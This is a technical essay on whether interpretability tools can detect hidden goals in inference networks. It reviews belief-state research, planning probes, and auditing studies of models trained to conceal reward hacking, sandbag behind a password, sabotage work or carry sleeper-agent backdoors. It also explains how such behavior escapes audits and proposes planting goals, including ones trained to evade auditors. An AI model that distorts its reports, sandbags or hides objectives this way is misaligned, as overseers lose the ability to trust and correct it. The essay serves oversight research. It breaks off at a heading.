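b′ = b × P(x | fault) / (b × P(x | fault) + (1 − b) × P(x | no fault))

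and before the next hour it sets b to b′ + 0.02 × (1 − b′), to allow for new faults.

| Hour | b before the signal | Signal | b′ after the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | Alarm | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.347 | Alarm | 0.705 |
| 3 | 0.711 | Silence | 0.235 |

The same signals in the order silence, alarm, alarm would give a final value of 0.446, so a network that only counts alarms cannot match the filter. The filter can discard the signals because b contains all their information about the future.

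An investigator who suspects that a network filters in this way first looks for activations that encode b. After two alarms, the investigator overwrites those activations with the values that encode b = 0.347, as if there had been only one alarm. The chance of an alarm in the next hour is 0.2 + 0.7b, so the network's forecast should fall from 0.70 to 0.44. After many such trials, the investigator measures how much of the network's behavior the filter fails to predict (the unexplained remainder).

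### Belief states in transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for beliefs of this kind in a small transformer. They generated sequences from a hidden Markov model with three hidden states, each of which tends to persist and emit its own symbol. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and the exact beliefs for all possible histories form a fractal. This pattern matters because histories with nearby beliefs must lead to similar predictions, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) derives.

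The transformer had four layers and 64 activations per position, and it learned only to predict the next symbol. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to map its final activations to the exact beliefs. The map reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. It did about as well when they fitted it on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the histories, the map put every point near the center of the triangle.

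In a second process, some histories lead to different beliefs but the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between beliefs well (R² = 0.95) but matched distances between next-symbol predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept information that was not needed to predict the next symbol. The whole pattern appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all layers.

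Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how a transformer computes such beliefs. A filter takes the symbols one at a time, but a transformer's attention handles them in parallel. Piotrowski and colleagues worked out that attention could instead start from the average belief and add a separate correction for each earlier symbol. If each hidden state has a probability x of changing to each of the other two, the influence of a symbol n steps back should shrink as (1 − 3x)ⁿ. With x = 0.15, that is a factor of 0.55 per step, and the attention weights followed this curve closely.

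The theory also predicted that networks with a single attention head would do worse when x is above 1/3. In these cases, the influence of earlier symbols has to alternate between positive and negative, which one head cannot produce because its weights are never negative. Networks with one head did do worse, and adding a second head fixed the problem. This is better evidence than a good fit alone, since a wrong theory would be unlikely to predict where the network fails. But attention produces only the sum of corrections. A later layer transforms this sum into the posterior, and Piotrowski and colleagues have no full mathematical account of that step. This gap matters for the question of goals because a distortion could enter there without leaving any trace in the attention weights.

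### Overwriting a belief

Shai and colleagues say that they did not directly test whether the network uses the beliefs they found. A regression can't show that it does, because a network might contain information it doesn't use.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, tested this by intervening. Their sequences came from two processes that respond to each other's output. After the network was trained, a linear map recovered the beliefs about each process with an R² of at least 0.992. But in one arrangement, a map fitted to the untrained network reached 0.83, so a high R² is weaker evidence than it looks. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a benchmark that routinely compares results with an untrained transformer, and also tests whether the proposed states predict transitions in new data and have the right causal effects.

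For the intervention, Ehrlich and colleagues took the belief about one process from an unrelated sequence and wrote it into the network's activations. They then compared the network's next prediction with the one Bayes' rule gives for the new belief. In most arrangements, the edit closed 96.5 to 99.6 percent of the gap between the unedited prediction and the correct one. Mixing the old and new beliefs produced intermediate predictions, as it should. The best directions for reading a belief from the activations sometimes had little effect on the output, so the researchers had to fit separate directions for writing.

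The edits worked less well in two arrangements, both involving the same simple process. Three of the four edits there closed between 69 and 90 percent of the gap, and the fourth left the prediction further from its target than it was without the edit. Ehrlich and colleagues do not know why. The networks predicted almost optimally, so near-perfect predictions do not guarantee that the expected mechanism produces them.

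Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) ran the experiment closest to the alarm problem, in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*. They trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on data in which a cause with two possible values influences two effects, much as a fault might cause both an alarm and an entry in the technician's log. They found a direction in the networks' activations that encodes which value of the cause the evidence favors. Pushing the activations along it changed the predictions of the cause and the unseen effect together, in roughly the proportion that Bayes' rule requires.

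Testing several predictions at once could expose a network that internally assigns a fault probability of 1/3 but reports 0.24. If the investigator gradually raised the internal probability, the forecasts of alarms and log entries would rise with it, while the reported fault probability would stay just below the threshold.

Mohammadpour and Franke also withheld some combinations of symbols from training. On these, one effect shifted the log-odds of the cause by the right amount, but two agreeing effects shifted them by less than twice as much. They traced the shortfall to the network's final normalization step, which amplified the belief too little. A fault predictor with this flaw would underestimate the probability of a fault when the alarm and the log both indicated one, and so prevent some repairs. From its outputs alone, this could look like a preference, but the mechanism has nothing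 to do with repairs.

These networks are tiny, and their data come from processes for which the experimenters can compute the exact beliefs. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied Llama 3.2, an ordinary language model. After the model read about a hundred numbers drawn from a normal distribution, its predictions approached that distribution, and its activations tracked the mean and spread. But the activations lay on a curved surface, which a linear map may describe badly.

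### When does a network count as running an algorithm?

Causal abstraction is the usual formal standard for showing that a network implements an algorithm. It begins with an alignment. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines this as assigning to each variable of the algorithm a set of neurons and a function that translates their activations into the variable's value. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the central requirement is that the network and the algorithm have the same counterfactual behavior, meaning that changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. Passing this test for every possible change would show that the network implements the algorithm, but investigators can usually try only a sample.

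Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and others proposed in 2022, also tests the parts of the network that should be irrelevant under the hypothesis. The investigator replaces activations with those from other inputs that should be equivalent under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, performance should not change. For example, if a machine's type has no influence on its fault probability, swapping the activations that carry the type between machines should not change the reports. If the network distorts its answers for type K, the swap would remove the distortion from type K machines and give it to others. But if type K is rare, a random sample of swaps may not include any type K machines.

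### From explanation to proof

A proof can cover every input, including rare ones. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by giving exponentially more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. The researchers used this explanation to write programs that compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. For anything the explanation leaves out, the programs use the worst case.

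| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 17 million inputs | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Use its division into separate components | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% at best | 2 million |

The shortest proofs give the weakest guarantees because the explanation they rely on is only approximately true. Among proofs of the same length, those based on a more faithful explanation of the particular network guaranteed a higher minimum. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade mechanistic explanations in general.

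Larger problems make the trade-off worse. Each number added to the sequence multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64, so running the network on all of them soon becomes impossible and only the short proofs remain. Errors in the explanation also compound. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the network's matrices separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst way, their error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that networks with many layers will often have this problem, because there may be no short explanation of why random errors cancel out.

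A proof also needs a formal statement of what the network should do. "Output the largest number" is easy to formalize, unlike the correct answer to most of a Predictor's queries. It may be more realistic to prove that changing the repair rule never moves the reported log-odds by more than some small amount. That bound can be stated without specifying the exact posterior, and proving it would extend the previous section's paired test to every input.

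### Too many explanations

Several algorithms can fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own. Each part had an average of 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical operations. When they started instead from two candidate algorithms, both fitted the network perfectly, in 159 places altogether. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, which is mildly encouraging if the network being studied has to answer many kinds of question.

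Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the network's behavior and lets people control it. Whether uniqueness matters for the question of goals depends on how the rival explanations differ. Two explanations might differ only in whether the network stores b as a probability or as log-odds, and neither allows for a preference. A rival that adds a correction for type K is more worrying, and it would fit the evidence equally well if the investigator had never intervened on a type K machine. An investigator who finds a good explanation should therefore look for rivals, work out which inputs they give different predictions for, and test those inputs.

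An alignment between a network and an algorithm can also mislead if the functions that translate between them are too flexible, because those functions can carry out the algorithm's computation themselves. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) offers a proof that an alignment always exists if the translating functions can be complicated enough, and tests this even on networks that do not solve the task. For example, an untrained network's activations might happen to preserve the whole list of alarms. A flexible function could then find b by running the filter on that list, although the network never computed b.

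Linear maps leave much less room for finding an algorithm that the network doesn't use, which counts in favor of the work on belief states. But they can also miss real inference. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves their second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, and the curved surfaces in Llama 3.2 suggest that larger models may need more flexible maps. An investigator who uses a more flexible map should check whether it finds the filter equally well in an untrained network, or finds a deliberately wrong algorithm in the trained one.

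### How much of the behavior must the explanation cover?

Even if a network does implement a filter, the filter may account for only 99 percent of its behavior, and the remaining 1 percent can include a distortion. On the original alarm problem, a network that always reports 0.1 diverges from the exact posterior by an average of 0.100 nats. The table counts that divergence as zero percent explained and perfect agreement with Bayes' rule as 100 percent. It shows what share Bayes' rule must account for before an investigator can rule out the false report of 0.24 after every alarm on the affected machines.

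| Machines affected | Share that excludes the distortion |
|---|---|
| All of them | More than 94.0% |
| 1 in 100 | More than 99.94% |
| 1 in 100,000 | More than 99.99994% |

Similarly, the 98 percent typical of the belief edits would exclude a distortion that affects all machines but not one that affects only a hundredth of them. If the investigator measures type K separately, 94 percent is enough there too.

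The share an investigator needs therefore depends on the claim. A claim about a fixed set of test questions needs no explanation of the network. A claim about all the questions the network will receive in use needs a high share for every type of question that matters, including rare types, and a limit on the combined effect the small remaining errors could have. A claim about every possible input requires a proof.

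Even a share of 100 percent would not rule out a tilted prior, because the network with the lower fault prior runs exactly the same update from a different starting belief. The experimenters who studied belief states knew the correct starting belief because they had written the process that generated the data. An investigator who had to estimate it from the network itself would find a flawless filter even if the prior were tilted.

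Knowing the mechanism still helps, because the investigator can read the starting belief for each type of machine and compare it with inspection records. An unusually low value for type K would stand out even if nobody had suspected that type. Overwriting the activations that carry the repair rule would also show whether the rule influences the starting belief. These checks can't rule out a fixed bias about machines that nobody has inspected.

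It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a network like the Predictor. Shai and colleagues point out that in realistic settings the exact beliefs have more dimensions than the network has room for, so the network would have to compress them. They also note that computing the exact beliefs for comparison becomes intractable. The investigator would then be looking for an approximate algorithm without knowing which one. Some plausible candidates involve internal search, so the investigator would also have to find out what the search is scoring.

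## What does a failed search for internal planning show?

Investigators can look for planning inside a network without knowing which inference algorithm it uses. A network that planned to prevent a repair would have to represent the possible consequences of its answer, generate candidate answers such as 0.33 and 0.24, score them by whether a repair would follow, and select the best. It would also need to represent its target, "no repair", and changing that target to "repair" should change its answers accordingly. Researchers have found several of these components in networks that play games or write text. A search that finds none of them is harder to interpret.

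### Probes, patching and attribution graphs

A probe is a small model that reads a fact from a network's activations. To test whether the alarm network represents future repairs, investigators would record its activations on many queries and label each query by whether a repair followed. They would then fit the probe on some of the queries and measure its accuracy on the rest. But the operator repairs exactly the machines whose alarms sound, so a probe that merely detected the alarm would predict repairs perfectly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) makes the same point about a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict that model's outputs far in advance, even though the model plans nothing.

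Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. Investigators run the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the repair rule. They then copy one component's activations from the second run into the first and see whether the answer changes. If it does, that component carried information that the answer depends on. Repeating this for every component shows which ones carry such information.

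Attribution graphs are meant to show the intermediate steps in a network's computation. Single neurons often respond to many unrelated things, so researchers train a substitute for part of the network, called a transcoder, whose units ("features") tend to respond to one concept each. For a given prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output, remove the weak links and group similar features. *Circuit Tracing* introduced this method for language models. The resulting graph describes the substitute, so researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing or strengthening features in the original network. The first version of the method took as given which earlier words the network attends to, so it couldn't explain why the network attends to them.

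### A chess network that looks ahead

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network alone. The network chooses a move in a single pass, much as the Predictor would give a probability. It also keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for a future move on the square where the piece would land.

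"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" examines about 22,500 puzzles that the chess network Leela solved and a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, the researchers found a small change to the board that altered Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then replaced Leela's activations on one square at a time with those from the changed board. Replacing them on the square where the player's second move would land reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability from 50 to 13 percent. Among the remaining squares, excluding the changed square and the square of the first move, the most influential one in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55. A small classifier (a probe) trained on Leela's activations identified the square of the second move with 92 percent accuracy, compared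 with 15 percent on a copy of Leela with random weights.

This is good evidence that Leela uses future moves to choose the current one. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play, which they would call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that Leela considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead varies a lot between positions.

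Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped at a given layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had found the winning move but the final output was a different one. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the late layers increasingly favored safe moves over aggressive ones. When the researchers adjusted the activations to counteract this preference, Leela solved 71.7 percent of them.

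In Leela, then, a preference outside the look-ahead can override the look-ahead's result. An inference network could similarly search without bias for explanations of an alarm, arrive at 1/3, and then lower the reported value to 0.24 in a late layer. An investigator who examined only what the search scored would conclude that the network aimed for accuracy. Sandmann and colleagues think Leela's preference for safety reflects what usually works in its training games, so even a real preference inside a network need not concern anything beyond the network's task.

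### Planned rhymes

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the earlier words to fit. In a separate test on 25 poems, they injected features for an unrelated word, and the line ended with that word 70 percent of the time.

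A model could also rhyme by improvising, choosing the last word only when it reaches the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen therefore count a representation as a plan only if it causes the model both to produce a later word and to prepare for that word. They gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it, while the smallest models always chose "a". Suppressing features for the planned word made "an" less likely. On rhyming couplets, however, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead.

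Other attempts to find planned rhymes have given conflicting results. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reports planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani and Watts, 2025) concludes that Gemma-2-2B improvises on the same poem task, although it sometimes plans when writing code. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) finds no plans at the line break in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing all the activations there with those from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced.

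The results may conflict partly because of where the researchers intervened. Maar and colleagues intervened at either the line break or the last word before it, whichever worked better. A small model might store the rhyme at the last word and retrieve it when needed, in which case Jacopin's intervention at the line break would have no effect. But intervening at the last word would also change the rhyme of a model that improvises, because that model needs information from the last word to choose a rhyme.

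Evidence of planning therefore has to come from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had models fill in the missing word. All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words in the second line had led up to it. This is some evidence of planning, but it doesn't show where the plan is. An investigator who tested only the line break could easily have concluded that there was no plan.

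### A target that researchers can move

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that learned by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128, that tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. When they replaced the 11 channels with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's most likely move at an important junction changed in 40 percent of mazes, compared with 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising one of the 32,768 activations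 at that stage often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze.

This comes closest to editing a represented goal. Yet moving the actual cheese redirected the network more reliably than any of the edits, so Mini and colleagues infer that it had other cheese-seeking mechanisms they hadn't found. The network had only 3.5 million parameters, and they knew which goal to look for. A search for an unknown goal in a large inference network would be much harder.

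### What is the search scoring?

An inference network could show many of the same signs without having a goal about the world. If it searched for the broken parts that best explain an alarm, a probe would find the candidates, patching would show that they affect the answer, and editing the alarm signal inside the network would redirect the search. The network would probably also represent future repairs, because the answers to questions such as whether the machine will be running tomorrow depend on them.

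To tell this harmless search from a worrying one, investigators need to know whether the network scores explanations by how well they fit the data or reports by whether they lead to a repair. Patching can help here too. If the search is harmless and the network is asked whether the fault already exists, replacing its representation of what its report will trigger should not change its answer.

If investigators think they have found the target, they can change it from "no repair" to "repair" and test the network under both repair rules. After an alarm, the edit should raise the report from 0.24 to 1/3 if the operator repairs above 0.25, and lower it from 1/3 to 0.24 if the operator repairs below 0.25. If the investigators had found only the network's estimate of how common faults are, the edit would move both reports in the same direction. Opposite movements would be strong evidence that the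 target concerns what the report causes, especially if the same edit worked on other machines and other kinds of question.

### What finding nothing is worth

Suppose investigators try all this and find nothing. The value of that result is its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable it is if the network has no goal than if it has one:

P(nothing found | no goal) / P(nothing found | goal)

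If the tools never raise a false alarm, the top of this fraction is 1. The bottom is 1 − d, where the detection rate d is the probability that the tools find a goal if there is one. The last column below assumes that, before the search, the investigators thought there was a 10 percent chance that the network had a goal.

| Detection rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
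| 90% | 10 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 5.3% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 9.1% |

The alarm's silence is evidence of the same kind. Silence is eight times as likely without a fault as with one, a likelihood ratio of 8. The operator can learn the alarm's detection rate by opening machines and seeing which had faults. Nobody has a collection of inference networks known to have acquired goals by accident, so the best substitute is to plant goals in networks and count how many the search tools find.

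Attribution graphs probably don't have a high detection rate. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found features for planned words in about half of the poems. Neither figure is a detection rate, since the model may not have planned the other poems. If the detection rate were a quarter, the likelihood ratio would be 1.3, and if it were a half, the ratio would be 2. Lindsey and colleagues expect a failure to find problems to justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous.

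These graphs can miss planning by simplifying it. *Circuit Tracing* and Lindsey and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can affect several later layers directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy network whose computation is known. In that network, such a transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, and its explanation still matches the network's behavior. In the alarm network, the chain "this report would lead to a repair, so choose a lower one" might appear in the graph as a direct link from machine type to report, which looks like an ordinary belief about that type.

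A null result is more informative when the investigators also show that their tools work on the network in question. Jacopin's interventions at the line break made the injected word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, so they were strong enough to affect what the model wrote, but they didn't affect the rhyme. His final test, in which he replaced all the activations at the line break, didn't depend on a transcoder and could have detected an effect on as few as 1.4 percent of lines. Even so, he presents the result as a limit on where the original finding applies, not as a refutation of it.

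Investigators could run a similar check on an inference network by asking it whether a faulty machine will be running tomorrow. The right answer depends on whether the operator repairs the machine, so the investigators' tools should detect a representation of the repair that affects the network's answer. If the tools don't detect one in this case, then failing to detect one when the network is asked about the fault is very weak evidence that none exists.

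### Goals without a search

A detection rate applies only to the kinds of goal that the tools can detect. Suppose the tools find 90 percent of goals that a network pursues by explicit search and none that it pursues in other ways. If half of all networks with goals used explicit search and half used other methods, the overall detection rate would be 45 percent and the likelihood ratio about 1.8. Even tools that detected explicit search perfectly would raise the ratio only to 2.

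Networks can perform complicated tasks without a single recognizable procedure. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate, "near 92", with a separate calculation that the last digit is 5. They found no sign of the method taught in schools, although the model described that method when they asked how it got the answer.

A preference could consist of many small habits in the same way. Suppose 46 parts of the alarm network each subtract 0.01 from the log-odds of a fault. Together they lower the report from 1/3 to 0.24 and prevent the repair. Removing any one of them raises the report only to about 0.242, so an investigator who patched one part at a time would probably see nothing unusual.

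Investigators can sometimes find a scattered preference if they know what it concerns. Sandmann and colleagues found Leela's preference for safe moves, which did not result from its look-ahead, by measuring how much each layer favored familiar chess concepts such as king safety. For an inference network, investigators could choose a concept such as "repair" or "maintenance cost" and test whether adjusting the activations against it changes the reported probability of a fault. This method would miss a preference about anything they hadn't thought to test.

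If the 46 habits respond to the repair rule, they all use information about it. Investigators could replace that information where it enters the network and see the whole shift at once, without finding any of the habits. But this amounts to changing the rule in the query, so looking inside the network adds little to the paired test. If the habits don't depend on the rule, the network may contain no representation of repairs that influences its answer, and a search for planning would have nothing to find, even though the operator would still lose the repairs.

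## Do detection methods find optimizers that were planted on purpose?

To measure a tool's detection rate, researchers can plant goals in some networks and see how many the tool finds. They need clean networks too, since a tool that flags every network finds every planted goal. If the tools detect a fraction d of planted goals and wrongly flag a fraction f of clean networks, then finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of

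(1 − f) / (1 − d)

If the tools flag half of the clean networks, a detection rate of 90 percent gives a ratio of only 5, instead of 10.

Small trials leave the detection rate d very uncertain. A tool that finds three out of three planted goals could still have a detection rate as low as 37 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level, because a tool with that rate would find all three about 5 percent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). If it finds 20 out of 20, the rate could still be as low as 86 percent.

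### Writing a program into the weights

The most controlled way to plant something is to write it directly into a network. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. The investigator then knows what every part of the network does and can check whether a tool finds the planted program in the right place. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) collects 121 such programs with their weights. They tried to have GPT-4-turbo write the programs, but it got only 57 of 101 right, so people had to write the rest.

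Compiled networks are unrealistically tidy. *InterpBench* (2024) provides a harder test with 85 transformers, each trained to run a compiled program in a known part of the network while the other parts play no role in it. It also includes one transformer trained to follow a circuit that researchers had proposed for a simple language task.

Someone could compile the alarm problem into two networks in the same way, one a plain Bayesian filter and the other the same filter with an extra rule: "For machines of type K, if this report would lead to a repair, report just below the threshold." A tool that can't tell these two networks apart is unlikely to find such a rule in a trained network. A tool that can tell them apart might still fail on a trained network. The *Tracr* paper calls such tests "a minimum bar rather than a full validation", since nobody is likely to compile a full language model.

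### Models trained to keep a secret

A goal trained into a large model is a more realistic target. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in whatever scores its answers, and to conceal this objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of four human teams found the objective without being told what it was. Because all four teams studied the same model, this result mostly shows how much teams differ and doesn't establish a 75 percent detection rate for hidden objectives in general.

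The same people can't repeat the exercise, because they know the answer afterwards. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with AI agents. A single agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, and found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. The tools were the same, so the detection rate also depends on who uses them and how much effort they spend. The researchers had used this test model while developing the agents, which may have inflated the result. Another of their agents, which held hundreds of conversations at a time, found 7 of 10 behaviors planted in other test models, though a person had to review the transcripts.

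AuditBench extends the approach to 56 models, all built on the same 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. Each has one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery, inventing citations, or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Half of the models learned the behavior from 3,000 example conversations, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had behaved that way.

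Sheshadri and colleagues found that, at this stage, models trained on documents confessed to the behavior in about 51 percent of tests, and models trained on conversations in about 9 percent. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method. The stronger method, which also penalized confessions, reduced the rates to about 2 and 1 percent, respectively.

The investigator was an AI agent that made ten guesses at the end of each run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model with each set of tools. The table gives some of the results.

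| Tools available to the agent | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus automatically written openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from a separate testing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a copy of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

Some tools made the agent worse. The copy steered towards honesty often produced confessions to faults that the model didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on them. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. For the same 14 behaviors, the success rate averaged over tools was 51.3 percent for models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, and 22.2 percent for models trained on conversations with the stronger.

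These results are discouraging for auditing an inference network. The best tools made a model produce text outside its usual role as an assistant, which revealed what it had learned. The Predictor outputs only a number, so they would not work on it. An investigator could still read and edit its activations, but tools that do this helped much less in AuditBench. They raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models, hardly changed it on models that were trained on conversations and had the weaker concealment, and lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points where the concealment was stronger.

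The agent failed partly because it made poor use of the evidence its tools provided. For example, some models had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. One tool correctly identified features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have done better with the same tool, so these rates could rise without any progress in interpretability.

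AuditBench can't measure how often its agent would report a planted behavior in a model that has none. All 56 models have a planted behavior, the agent is told that there is one to find, and it always makes ten guesses.

### Audits with clean models mixed in

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) audited five models. Two were clean, and three were versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to study the results. The auditor identified all five models correctly.

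The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts from the other two contained clear sabotage, and even statements of intent, but this evidence disappeared when the agent averaged over thousands of transcripts. Similarly, an average divergence from the exact posterior can hide a distortion confined to type K machines. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to avoid detection, which made them easier to detect.

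In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to score badly on tests of ability unless a password appeared in the prompt. The other three were benign. The team could also give any model odd habits that didn't affect its scores, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team spent up to 160 person-hours looking for the underperforming models. It flagged one of them, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three benign models, so it classified one of the five correctly. With up to 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

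Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that five models are too few to estimate the rate of either misses or false alarms. But the result shows how much the false alarm rate depends on the clean models, because their odd habits looked like evidence of concealment. A network that makes ordinary mistakes on every subject will have many such habits.

### Behavior behind a trigger

Researchers can also plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on backdoored language models called sleeper agents. These models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024.

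The researchers recorded a model's activations on two short texts in which an assistant answers "Are you a helpful AI?", one with "yes" and the other with "no". They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction, then measured how far each new prompt's activations lay along it. A prompt that would trigger the bad code scored higher than a harmless one about 99.3 percent of the time, though neither text was about dates or code. On a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor, the same method correctly found no difference between the two kinds of prompt.

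But directions chosen at random sometimes worked nearly as well, and the best of 1,000 scored 95.3 percent. The trigger must therefore have had an unusually large effect on the activations, and the researchers say the planting process may have caused this.

The test also addressed a narrower question than an auditor would ask. It showed that a probe can pick out dangerous prompts in a model that contains a backdoor. An auditor who had only prompts dated 2023 would have had no dangerous prompts for the probe to pick out. Similarly, a probe for distorted reports might detect nothing until a type K machine came up.

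### The missing experiment

None of these studies planted a goal in an inference network or a GFlowNet. Such an experiment looks feasible, and in some ways easier than the work on language models. On small problems, researchers could compare the network's output with the exact posterior to see precisely what the planting changed. Small networks also take little enough compute that researchers could train many of them.

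Suppose that the machine has 12 parts, each either working or broken, which gives 4,096 combinations. Each query states the alarms, the machine's type and the repair rule. The people planting the optimizers train 180 networks. A third are trained only for accuracy. Another third are also rewarded in training whenever a report prevents the repair of a type K machine. The rest are decoys whose errors serve no outcome and come from causes such as a fault prior that is too low or a doubled penalty for missed faults.

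The bonus can be small. On the original alarm problem, lowering the report after an alarm from 1/3 to 0.25 prevents the repair and adds only about 0.017 to the average penalty, so any bonus larger than that makes the false report score best. The repair rule must also vary during training. If it were always "repair above 0.25", the network could memorize a low number for type K and learn a habit instead of a goal. Because the bonus jumps at the threshold, the planters would have to smooth it or let the network learn by trial and error.

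Even with a varying rule, the planters couldn't be sure the network had learned to search for a good report. They could compile an explicit search into some networks and train fixed habits into others, then measure the detection rate for each kind. In a GFlowNet version, they could double the score of every causal graph that contains a certain arrow whenever the query states that the arrow's presence would lead to a repair. Doubling the score for every query would produce another decoy, because the bias would not depend on how the answer would be used.

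The three groups should have similar average accuracy. Otherwise, auditors could sort the networks by their penalties without finding any goals. Auditors should not know how many networks have planted goals. For each network, they should estimate the probability that it has one and name the outcome it favors. Separate teams could work with answers alone, with paired tests that vary the repair rule, and with full access to the weights, to show how much each kind of access helps. If a team found 54 of the 60 planted goals, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 80 to 96 percent. In a later round, the people planting the goals could train networks to evade the auditors' methods, for example by rewarding exact answers on problems that look like tests.

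### Are planted goals easier to find?

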